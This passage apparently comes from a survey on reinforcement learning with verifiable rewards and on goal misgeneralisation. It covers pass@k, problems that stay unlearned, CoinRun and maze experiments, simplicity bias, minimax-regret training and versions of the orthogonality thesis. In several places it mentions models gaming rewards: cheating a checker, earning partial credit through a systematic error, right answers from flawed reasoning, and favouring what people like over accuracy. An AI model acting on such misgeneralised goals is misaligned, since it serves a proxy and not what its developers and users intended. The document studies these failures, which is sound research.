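Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If one of eight answers is right, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The penalty for drifting may still change the weights, but the group gives no information about how to solve the problem.

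If each of k answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. For k = 8, this is about 96% when p = 0.5% and 75% when p = 3.5%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also uses this formula to bound p from observed failures. If 256 attempts at a problem all fail, one can be 95% confident that p is below about 1.2%. At p = 1.2%, all eight attempts in a group would still fail 91% of the time.

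The relevant p is the current model's, and training on other problems can raise it. But a behaviour that the model never samples gets no reinforcement, whether it is a clever proof or a way of cheating the checker.

### Raising and suppressing a behaviour before training

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability of a behaviour matters by changing it before reinforcement learning. The target behaviour was producing a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates. They trained one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and another to avoid it. They then rewarded the models only for producing the whole quotation, with a deduction for extra text.

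| Model | Version | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Raised | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | Raised | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Raised | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Raised | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |
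| All four | Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A model with a starting probability of 3.52% learned, although it made no visible progress for about 40 training steps. Starting probabilities of 0.48% and 0.31% were too low, at least with this amount of training. The clearest evidence comes from comparing copies of the same model. The smallest model hardly learned when it started at 0.31%, but it reached 92.5% after the earlier training had raised its starting probability to 7.96%.

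These results do not establish a general threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. The unmodified models differ in more than their starting probabilities, and the rise from 0.48% to 10.0% is twentyfold, so that model might have finished learning the behavior with longer training. The models that stayed at 0.00% showed no such rise. Each figure comes from 10,000 samples, so their true probability was probably below 0.03%.

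Clay and colleagues also tried a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress. The reward was higher when fewer single-character edits were needed to turn the model's output into the quotation. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. The unmodified Qwen3-8B and all the suppressed models stayed at zero.

The effect was larger on a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A second language model judged the attempts and gave partial credit for five milestones, from setting up a valid method to subtracting the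 repeated pair.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved this problem in 3.92% of attempts. Training raised this to 10.2% with the right-or-wrong reward and to 92.2% with partial credit. A starting probability that was high enough for the quotation was therefore too low here with the right-or-wrong reward. A copy of the model whose initial success rate had been raised to 26.6% reached about 86% with either reward. The suppressed copy never gave the right answer, although its average reward rose to about 0.6 with partial credit. Clay and colleagues interpret this rise as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But the reward for answering 118, the result of not subtracting the repeated pair, is also exactly 0.6, so the model may have learned to make that mistake.

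They conclude that a dense, accurate reward can teach a model behaviour with vanishingly small initial probability, but their results support a weaker claim. At a success rate of 3.92% per attempt, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a right answer, so the behaviour was already present, though rare. When the behaviour was close to absent, the dense reward did not produce it. The mathematical test also used the same single problem for training and evaluation, and whoever wrote the milestones had to know the solution.

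### Problems that stay unlearned after correct answers

A model may sample a correct answer and be rewarded for it, yet still not learn to solve the problem reliably. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models with GRPO on mathematics problems, with eight answers per group. They call a problem hard if the model initially solves it in fewer than 10% of attempts. They call a hard problem unlearnable if the model answers it correctly at least once during training but still solves it in fewer than 10% of attempts after accuracy on separate test problems has levelled off. They estimate this final success rate from 32 attempts.

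| Outcome for hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct answer in training | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The first two rows include only problems that ended up in the same group in each of three training runs, so the columns do not add up to 100%. Between 41% and 54% of the problems in these two rows were unlearnable.

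The obvious explanation is that correct answers were too rare, or that the algorithm's safeguards against large changes cancelled their effect. Chen, He and Zhao tried several remedies:

- They kept exactly one correct answer in every group of eight, reusing earlier ones when the model produced none.
- They relaxed GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can change in one update. In a separate run they removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model.
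- They trained on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64 answers.
- They trained the smallest model to imitate correct answers from a larger one.
- They added similar problems and subproblems written by GPT-5.
- They trained on the other problems first and added the unlearnable ones later.

None of these closed the gap. The models learned the subproblems easily but did not go on to solve the original problems.

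To explain this, they computed each problem's gradient, the direction in which its correct answers would move the weights. They then compared the gradients of different problems using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Unlearnable problems had much lower similarity to the rest of the training set, so progress on other problems helped little with them. One such problem asks for the positive integer x that satisfies x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379². The left side is always the square of x² + 3x + 1, which gives x = 18. Five new problems used the same idea with different numbers, but their gradients had a similarity of only 0.30 to the original's. For the same family of models, similarities among easy problems were above 0.7.

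The reasoning behind correct answers was also worse on unlearnable problems. In one example, a boy earns $1 for his first hour of babysitting, $2 for his second and so on up to $6, and then starts again at $1. In 39 hours he completes six rounds of $21 and earns another $6, for a total of $132. The model added up the first few hours incorrectly to get $44, then multiplied by three for no good reason and got $132. This answer earns the full reward, but the method would fail on almost any other problem.

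Low gradient similarity explains why practice on other problems does not help, but it does not by itself explain why training directly on correct answers fails. Part of the reason may be that some correct answers come from lucky mistakes, each of which pushes the model towards a different error. When Chen, He and Zhao trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while accuracy on the test problems fell, which looks like memorisation. "Unlearnable" therefore means that the model did not learn the problem in this training process before general progress stopped. They tested no model larger than three billion parameters.

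More training on text before reinforcement learning might help a model learn to solve hard problems. Two versions of a Llama model that had received 20 billion extra tokens of such training had more similar gradients on hard problems. The comparison covered only gradients and did not test whether reinforcement learning would then have solved those problems.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, the expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that a group of k answers contains a success.

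Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, a pattern known as sharpening. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.1%, so average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to about 45%. But 256 attempts were already practically certain to solve A before training, so pass@256 for A barely changes. The chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%, which lowers average pass@256 from 96% to 61%.

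*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of current RLVR models come from the base model and are limited by it. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, extended what a model could solve.

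A high pass@k can come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of the 25 problems they checked on the elementary benchmark GSM8K, and for five of six on AIME, leaving out an ambiguous case. Their programming results are also harder to explain by luck, because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

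Pass@k also depends on the test conditions. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) compares base and trained models under a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response. Training lowered pass@256 from 51.2% to 48.3% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but for one with 4 billion it went from 63.3% to 64.2%. The larger model exceeded the limit in 21.6% of attempts before training and 1.2% after, so training taught it, among other things, to finish within the limit. Adding instructions about how to approach the problems raised the smaller base model's pass@256 to 54.4% without any training.

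Even under ideal conditions, pass@k cannot show that a model lacks an ability. A model that gives every token some positive probability will write every possible proof if sampled enough times, so saying that the base model can solve a problem means little without a limit on k. A high pass@256 score also does not make a model useful unless someone can tell which of the 256 answers is right.

### New abilities or sharper ones

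Pass@256 can fall even when training teaches a model to solve new problems, because losses on other problems can outnumber the gains. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that the GRPO-trained model solved 5.4% of problems that the base model had not solved, but failed on 6.3% that the base model had solved.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why losses are likely. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already very close to 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the answers the model already gives most often. When they trained from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model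 only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, because subtracting the group's mean reward leaves every attempt with a score of zero. A rule that scores wrong answers −1 without subtracting the mean can still learn by making those answers less likely.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Sharpening appeared when the models had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. The first result is a counterexample to the claim that RLVR always sharpens, although 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the crossover that Yue and colleagues found.

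If RLVR were literally sharpening, making the base model's likely answers likelier would give the same result. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a 4-billion-parameter model and 120 AIME problems. Their procedure aims to raise the probability of each whole response to the fourth power, so that a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. It brought no consistent gain on AIME, whereas reinforcement learning had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

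They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the full gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" was enough to raise pass@1 to 13.2%. The base model evidently had most of the skills it needed, but a few token choices kept it from using them. With 256 attempts, the base model with substituted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so the higher accuracy did not require losing as much variety as the trained model had. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise finds that RLVR changed the probabilities of outputs but not the internal representations of errors in arithmetic.

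Learning from a teacher's solutions can extend the range of problems a model solves. Cai and colleagues found the problems that each of five models failed to solve in 256 attempts or solved only rarely. They trained the models on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems and then applied GRPO, repeating the whole process three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the base models had failed to solve, the new models solved 226.

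Some of those 226 successes may be luck. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem will fail in all 256 attempts 46% of the time, and may then solve it within the next 256 without having learned anything. Luck does not explain the rise in the average, but the test conditions may have affected that too. One base model, already trained to reason at length, solved only 15.2% of problems on a fairly easy benchmark at the first attempt, and a length limit may have cut off its answers. The method also uses a teacher, so the results do not show what rewards alone can do.

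Newer results from larger models do not settle the question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. Its evidence is a model with 14 billion parameters whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, that is a drop from 20 solved to 19. *LUMOS* (2026) compares models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and finds that RLVR's advantage over supervised training is smaller in the larger model. It suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in small models but mainly makes sampling more efficient in large ones. The advantage could also shrink because supervised training works better in large models. Neither comparison includes a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so both are weak evidence about the largest systems.

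Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has the ability in one sense, but 256 attempts would include a success only about 2.5% of the time. Training that raises the success rate to 90% makes the solution available in practice, even though the base model could have written every one of those responses.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to solve problems that the base model almost never solves in full. Suppose a solution needs two steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time, independently of the other. It then solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. If it practises on easier problems until it gets each step right 90% of the time, it should solve the original problem in 81% of attempts. This works only if the model can combine the steps, which the models that learned GPT-5's subproblems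 often failed to do.

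## Which goal is acquired when several earn the same reward

Even when training finds a policy that earns nearly all the available reward, that policy may fit more than one goal, as with the mouse whose cheese was always in the same corner. Training depends only on the agent's actions and the rewards that follow, and these are the same whether the mouse is heading for the corner or the cheese. The reward therefore doesn't favour either goal, however long training lasts.

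### What the reward leaves open

In symbols, Friedl and colleagues' test for ambiguity between the training objective U and another objective Ũ is that, under every condition σ in the set S of training conditions,

{policies that maximise U} = {policies that maximise Ũ}.

The two objectives may conflict outside S. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some condition, every policy that maximises Ũ scores far below the best possible on U. Moving the cheese creates such a condition.

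Their lemma links ambiguity to goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is optimal for U throughout S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that competently optimises Ũ under new conditions and does very badly on U. One such agent follows the best policy for U in training conditions and the best policy for Ũ everywhere else. It is optimal for U throughout training, so by assumption the strategy may output it.

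The lemma does not give the probability that an agent acquires a particular goal. It assumes that training does not favor any of the agents that fit the reward, whereas real training has an inductive bias that makes some of them more likely than others. The goal an agent acquires then depends on the network, its starting weights, the order of the agent's experience, and chance.

Removing the ambiguity doesn't always help. If the engineer who labels code for an agent makes mistakes in a pattern the agent can learn, "report what the engineer would say" earns more reward than "report whether the code is correct". Friedl and colleagues prove that, in that case, every agent that is optimal under all conditions reports what the engineer would say.

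### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the first experimental demonstrations of the phenomenon. In the best-known example, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

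When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Training agents with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced this failure, and larger percentages reduced it further.

"Move right" and "go to the wall" both explain the original behaviour, so the next test used an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached this wall, it kept moving right. But the network's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. So the part of the network that chose actions had learned "right" while the critic had learned "the wall", although the reward had always been for the coin.

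The experiment doesn't establish why the agent learned the goal "move right". Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal may depend on features the network learns more easily, or may give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Their game of keys and chests illustrates the second possibility. Each chest takes one key, and only opening chests gives a reward. The agents trained with twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

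### Colour, shape and chance

In another of these experiments, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests a preference for colour over shape. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that, in the shrunken images the network received, the lines were invisible about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time.

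They redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained more than 1,000 agents in smaller mazes. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light, and the network receives red, green and blue as separate images. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line in the green image would also go for a green line, while one that had used the red image would go for the yellow gem. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines explained about 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

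The agents in each group of 100 differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Of a further 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Any ranking of goals by how readily training produces them can therefore only be probabilistic. The candidates also have to include goals that people would not think of, such as "go to whatever is bright in the green image".

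### Predicting preferences from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history predicts which objects it will pursue later. Their agents moved through random 8-by-8 mazes, each with one goal object, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Three colours and four shapes made twelve possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

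Each test maze contained two objects. There were 24 objects, some with a new colour or one of two new shapes, which made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. This training did not determine how an agent should choose between two objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the difference between two objects' scores set the odds that the agent would choose one over the other. For example, if an agent prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, it should prefer A to C at 9 to 1.

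Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This average also includes about 190 agents added to study training with an unrewarded second object in the maze. The agents had therefore acquired fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen together.

Shape generally outweighed colour, the opposite of the apparent preference in the earlier maze. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. There were exceptions, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which preferred red objects to diamonds.

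Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, although neither earned it any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because the first agent already headed for red objects after the first stage, so it could earn the reward without learning much about crosses. Reversing the order of the stages made a large difference only when the goals shared a feature.

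### How latent policy gradients work

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training changes them:

1. Each object has a colour and a shape, recorded in a list φ. A table S, called the saliency matrix, converts the hidden numbers w into a value for each feature. The object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, or φ·Sw.
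2. Reaching no object has a value of 0. In a maze with only the goal object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = e^v/(1 + e^v). With two objects, the probability of choosing each is proportional to e raised to its value.
3. For each training stage, the method raises p + τh(p) by gradient ascent. Here h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is 1/2, so a larger τ keeps the agent further from perfect reliability.
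4. The next stage starts from the hidden numbers that the last one produced.
5. The method compares the predicted choices with those of the real agents, then adjusts S, τ and the initial hidden value to reduce the error over all the agents together.

When the maze contains only the goal, the gradient in step 3 is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

The same factor p(1 − p) slows learning when success is rare. The gradient reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so each stage raises the goal's value to 1/τ and then stops. Geometrically, each stage moves w by the shortest route to the plane where φ·Sw = 1/τ.

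A simplified example reproduces all the main effects of training history. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, every value starts at 0, and 1/τ is 2. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. If the agent next trains on a red cross, it starts with a value of 1 from red and needs 1 more, which red and cross share equally.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
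|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Diamonds keep their value after the second stage, red gains value from repetition, and the value red already has limits how much the cross gains. The order doesn't matter in the last row because the two goals share no feature.

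The full method has 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with a version that treats all stages as simultaneous and another that uses only the last stage.

| Version | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 87.1% |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% |

These percentages come from the same agents used for the fitting, but the prediction error was almost as low on training sequences left out of it. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of two-stage agents. Its average error (KL divergence) was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for giving every outcome the same probability.

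The full method's accuracy falls to 79.0% when the calculation leaves out episodes where the agent reached neither object. This adjustment can't change which object the method predicts, so the fall probably comes from pairs that the agents mostly ignored, which the first calculation would have dropped as near-ties. Some of the remaining error may be due to chance, because each training sequence had only one agent and a new seed alone can change an agent's preference.

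### Simplicity bias

The saliency matrix describes which features this kind of network learns easily, but only after fitting it to the agents' behaviour. Simplicity bias is a more general explanation, according to which training tends to find simple functions before complex ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a calculation. They predict that a network trained on N labelled examples will settle on the function with the lowest total of

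bits to describe the function + N × extra bits per label,

where the second term measures how much worse the function predicts the labels than the best possible function does.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, and a more robust rule takes 1,100 bits but saves 0.1 bits per label. The robust rule takes fewer bits in total once there are more than 10,000 examples. More data can also cause harm. If a third rule takes 5,100 bits and exploits quirks of the training data to save another 0.01 bits per label, it takes fewer bits in total than the robust rule above 400,000 examples.

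Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with three clues to the label: the digit's shape, its colour and a watermark. They measured how hard each clue was to learn separately and used those measurements to predict when a network would switch from one clue to another. The predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

Under the formula, if two goals always recommend the same actions in training, the more complex one saves nothing per example, so no amount of similar data makes up for its complexity. Once even a few examples distinguish the goals, the saving is positive, and switching to the more complex goal becomes worthwhile with enough data.

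*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from reinforcement learning. A mouse moved around an open 11 by 11 grid. In the paper's most detailed example, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Early in training, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top left, but passed through the cheese when it could do so on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

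At each change, the shortfall in reward fell sharply and the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, rose. Roughly, this coefficient is higher when fewer nearby settings of the weights work about as well. Elliott and colleagues prove that an idealised Bayesian learner makes a similar trade-off, preferring the policy with the lower nG + λ log n, where n is the number of episodes, G the average shortfall and λ the coefficient. How closely gradient descent follows this learner is still an open question.

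One objection is that simplicity may explain too little. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that one could interpret any preference of a learning algorithm as some kind of preference for simplicity. Marty and colleagues partly avoid this problem. They define a simple function as one the network learns quickly, but they measure learning speed separately before predicting which clue the network will use. Nobody has comparable measurements for most of the goals an advanced AI system might acquire.

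### A simple goal and a simple network

A goal can be simple to describe even if a network that pursues it has to be complex. "Reach the cheese" is as short as "reach the corner". But in an open grid, a network can reach the top left corner by moving up and left without using the image, while a cheese-seeking network must find both the mouse and the cheese and compare their positions. In a maze with walls, both networks need to plan a route, so the difference in complexity may be much smaller.

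A goal that is odd to write down can still be easy for a network to compute. An example is "go to whatever is bright in the green image", when the network receives the green image as one of its inputs.

A network's complexity can even change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. In every run by Elliott and colleagues, the local learning coefficient gradually fell during the final phase, although the mouse's policy hardly changed. The coefficient therefore measures how a network implements a policy, and it cannot be determined from the goal alone. Anyone who argues that training favours simple goals, including by counting possible goals, has to show that simple goals also lead to simple networks.

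How simple a goal is to learn also depends on what the network has already learned. If it already recognises cheese for some other purpose, pursuing cheese adds little complexity. Marty and colleagues make a similar point about pretraining, which can make otherwise complex functions easy to learn.

### How much history matters

Path dependence means that the same training tasks can lead to different results if their order, the starting weights or other random details differ. The effects of changing the seed are evidence of this, as are the effects of order on goals that share a feature. Other results suggest that order matters less. Brown and Young's method gained nearly ten percentage points from using the goals of all the training stages instead of only the last, but less than one more point from also using their order.

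This comparison covers at most two stages of equal length. Longer sequences could make order matter more, and much longer training on the final goal might erase earlier preferences. Brown and Young mention the second possibility but do not test it.

The two explanations are compatible. In latent policy gradients, the saliency matrix represents how easily the network learns each feature, and the hidden numbers carry over what it learned before. The experiments suggest that, among goals that earn the same reward, an agent more readily acquires one that relies on features the network detects easily or already pursues. A goal that leads to frequent feedback may also have an advantage, but the evidence is weaker because the keys-and-chests game did not test this separately.

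### What varied training can rule out

The obvious remedy is to train in situations where the candidate goals require different actions. In CoinRun, it made a large difference when such situations made up 2% of training levels, but the share needed varies by environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share in three maze environments. When levels were drawn at random in fixed proportions, agents in two of the environments kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough.

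Their first theorem shows why having a few levels that distinguish the goals may not help. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that scores perfectly when the cheese is in the corner and ignores it elsewhere has an average score at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at this one.

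Training with a different objective, minimax regret, can remove this loophole. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. During training, one program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on such levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the agent can observe the whole level, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of the available levels.

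All the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing and the cheese was usually in the corner. The most flexible method, when given the true best score for each level, worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When it had to estimate the best score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. With no distinguishing levels at all, a method could succeed only if it could create some by editing other levels.

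The guarantee also requires that developers can construct the relevant situations and score them correctly. They could move the cheese, but they might score code incorrectly if it has a flaw too subtle for any of their engineers to spot. Each new kind of situation rules out only some goals. Moving the coin rules out "move right", but not "go to anything round and yellow".

Varied training may not help if the variation doesn't distinguish between the possible goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which agents earned rewards for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught them. They could also collect shields, which protected them but earned no reward directly. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step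 episodes fixed the problem because the agents then experienced times without monsters.

### From mazes to language models

Ambiguity between goals can arise in any type of network, including language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, the model often output "What's 6?" before the answer. "Ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question first" both fitted the examples, and the model followed the second. The examples were only in the prompt and did not change the model's weights.

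The more specific findings from mazes are much less likely to apply to language models. The preference for shape over colour was found in small image-processing networks with random starting weights, and even those networks did not show it for every object. A language model starts reinforcement learning with concepts and tendencies from pretraining, and its possible goals may not divide neatly into features like colour and shape. The percentages of distinguishing levels differed tenfold between simple mazes, so they can't serve as a target for language models.

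The effects of earlier training may be more relevant, because developers also train language models in stages. In the mazes, having a goal that already earned the reward made a new one harder to learn. If the same happens in language models, a model that first learned to give answers people like may learn little about accuracy from later training where the accurate answer is nearly always the one people like. Brown and Young did not test this, but developers could, by reversing the two stages and then asking questions where the answer people like is wrong.

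## Arguments from possible goals to likely goals

Developers can only run such tests on systems that exist, so people often predict the goals of more advanced AI by reasoning from the range of goals an AI could have. This reasoning also needs a premise about training, because a goal can be possible even if training would almost never produce it.

### Versions of the orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis, which is that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent AI could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. For example, a mind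 that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

In a footnote, he adds that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent any particular goal would be easy in practice. The same paper also claims that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the thesis, and a goal that is easy to state can be hard to train. For example, an agent rewarded only for reporting the exact number of grains on Boracay would almost certainly never receive a reward.

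Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, defends a narrower version: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

His main argument is that denying the thesis has implausible consequences. There would have to be some goal for which no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever produce an efficient agent. A society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. The argument is persuasive, but it supports only the claim that each goal has some suitable training process. Developers would still have to find that process, and the argument doesn't show which goals their existing methods will produce.

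Armstrong also argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. He cautions that in practice, designers will use particular methods probably aimed at a narrow range of goals. The main lesson for them, he says, is that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, defends a stronger version of the thesis, which is that an agent that wants paperclips need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the task of making paperclips requires. If people were paid a million dollars per paperclip, they would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips could use the same reasoning. *Orthogonality*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly holds that pursuing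 a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means to something else.

Both claims are about how hard it is to pursue a goal, not how hard it is to create an agent that pursues it. These difficulties can differ greatly. For example, transformers can compute parity but rarely learn to. The *Orthogonality* page acknowledges that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

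| Version | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Existence |
| Armstrong, narrower thesis | Highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any usable goal | Existence |
| Armstrong, on AI that people could build | If people can build human-level AI, they can give it almost any usable goal | Whether construction is possible |
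| Arbital, strong form | An agent need be no more complicated than its goal requires | Difficulty of pursuit |
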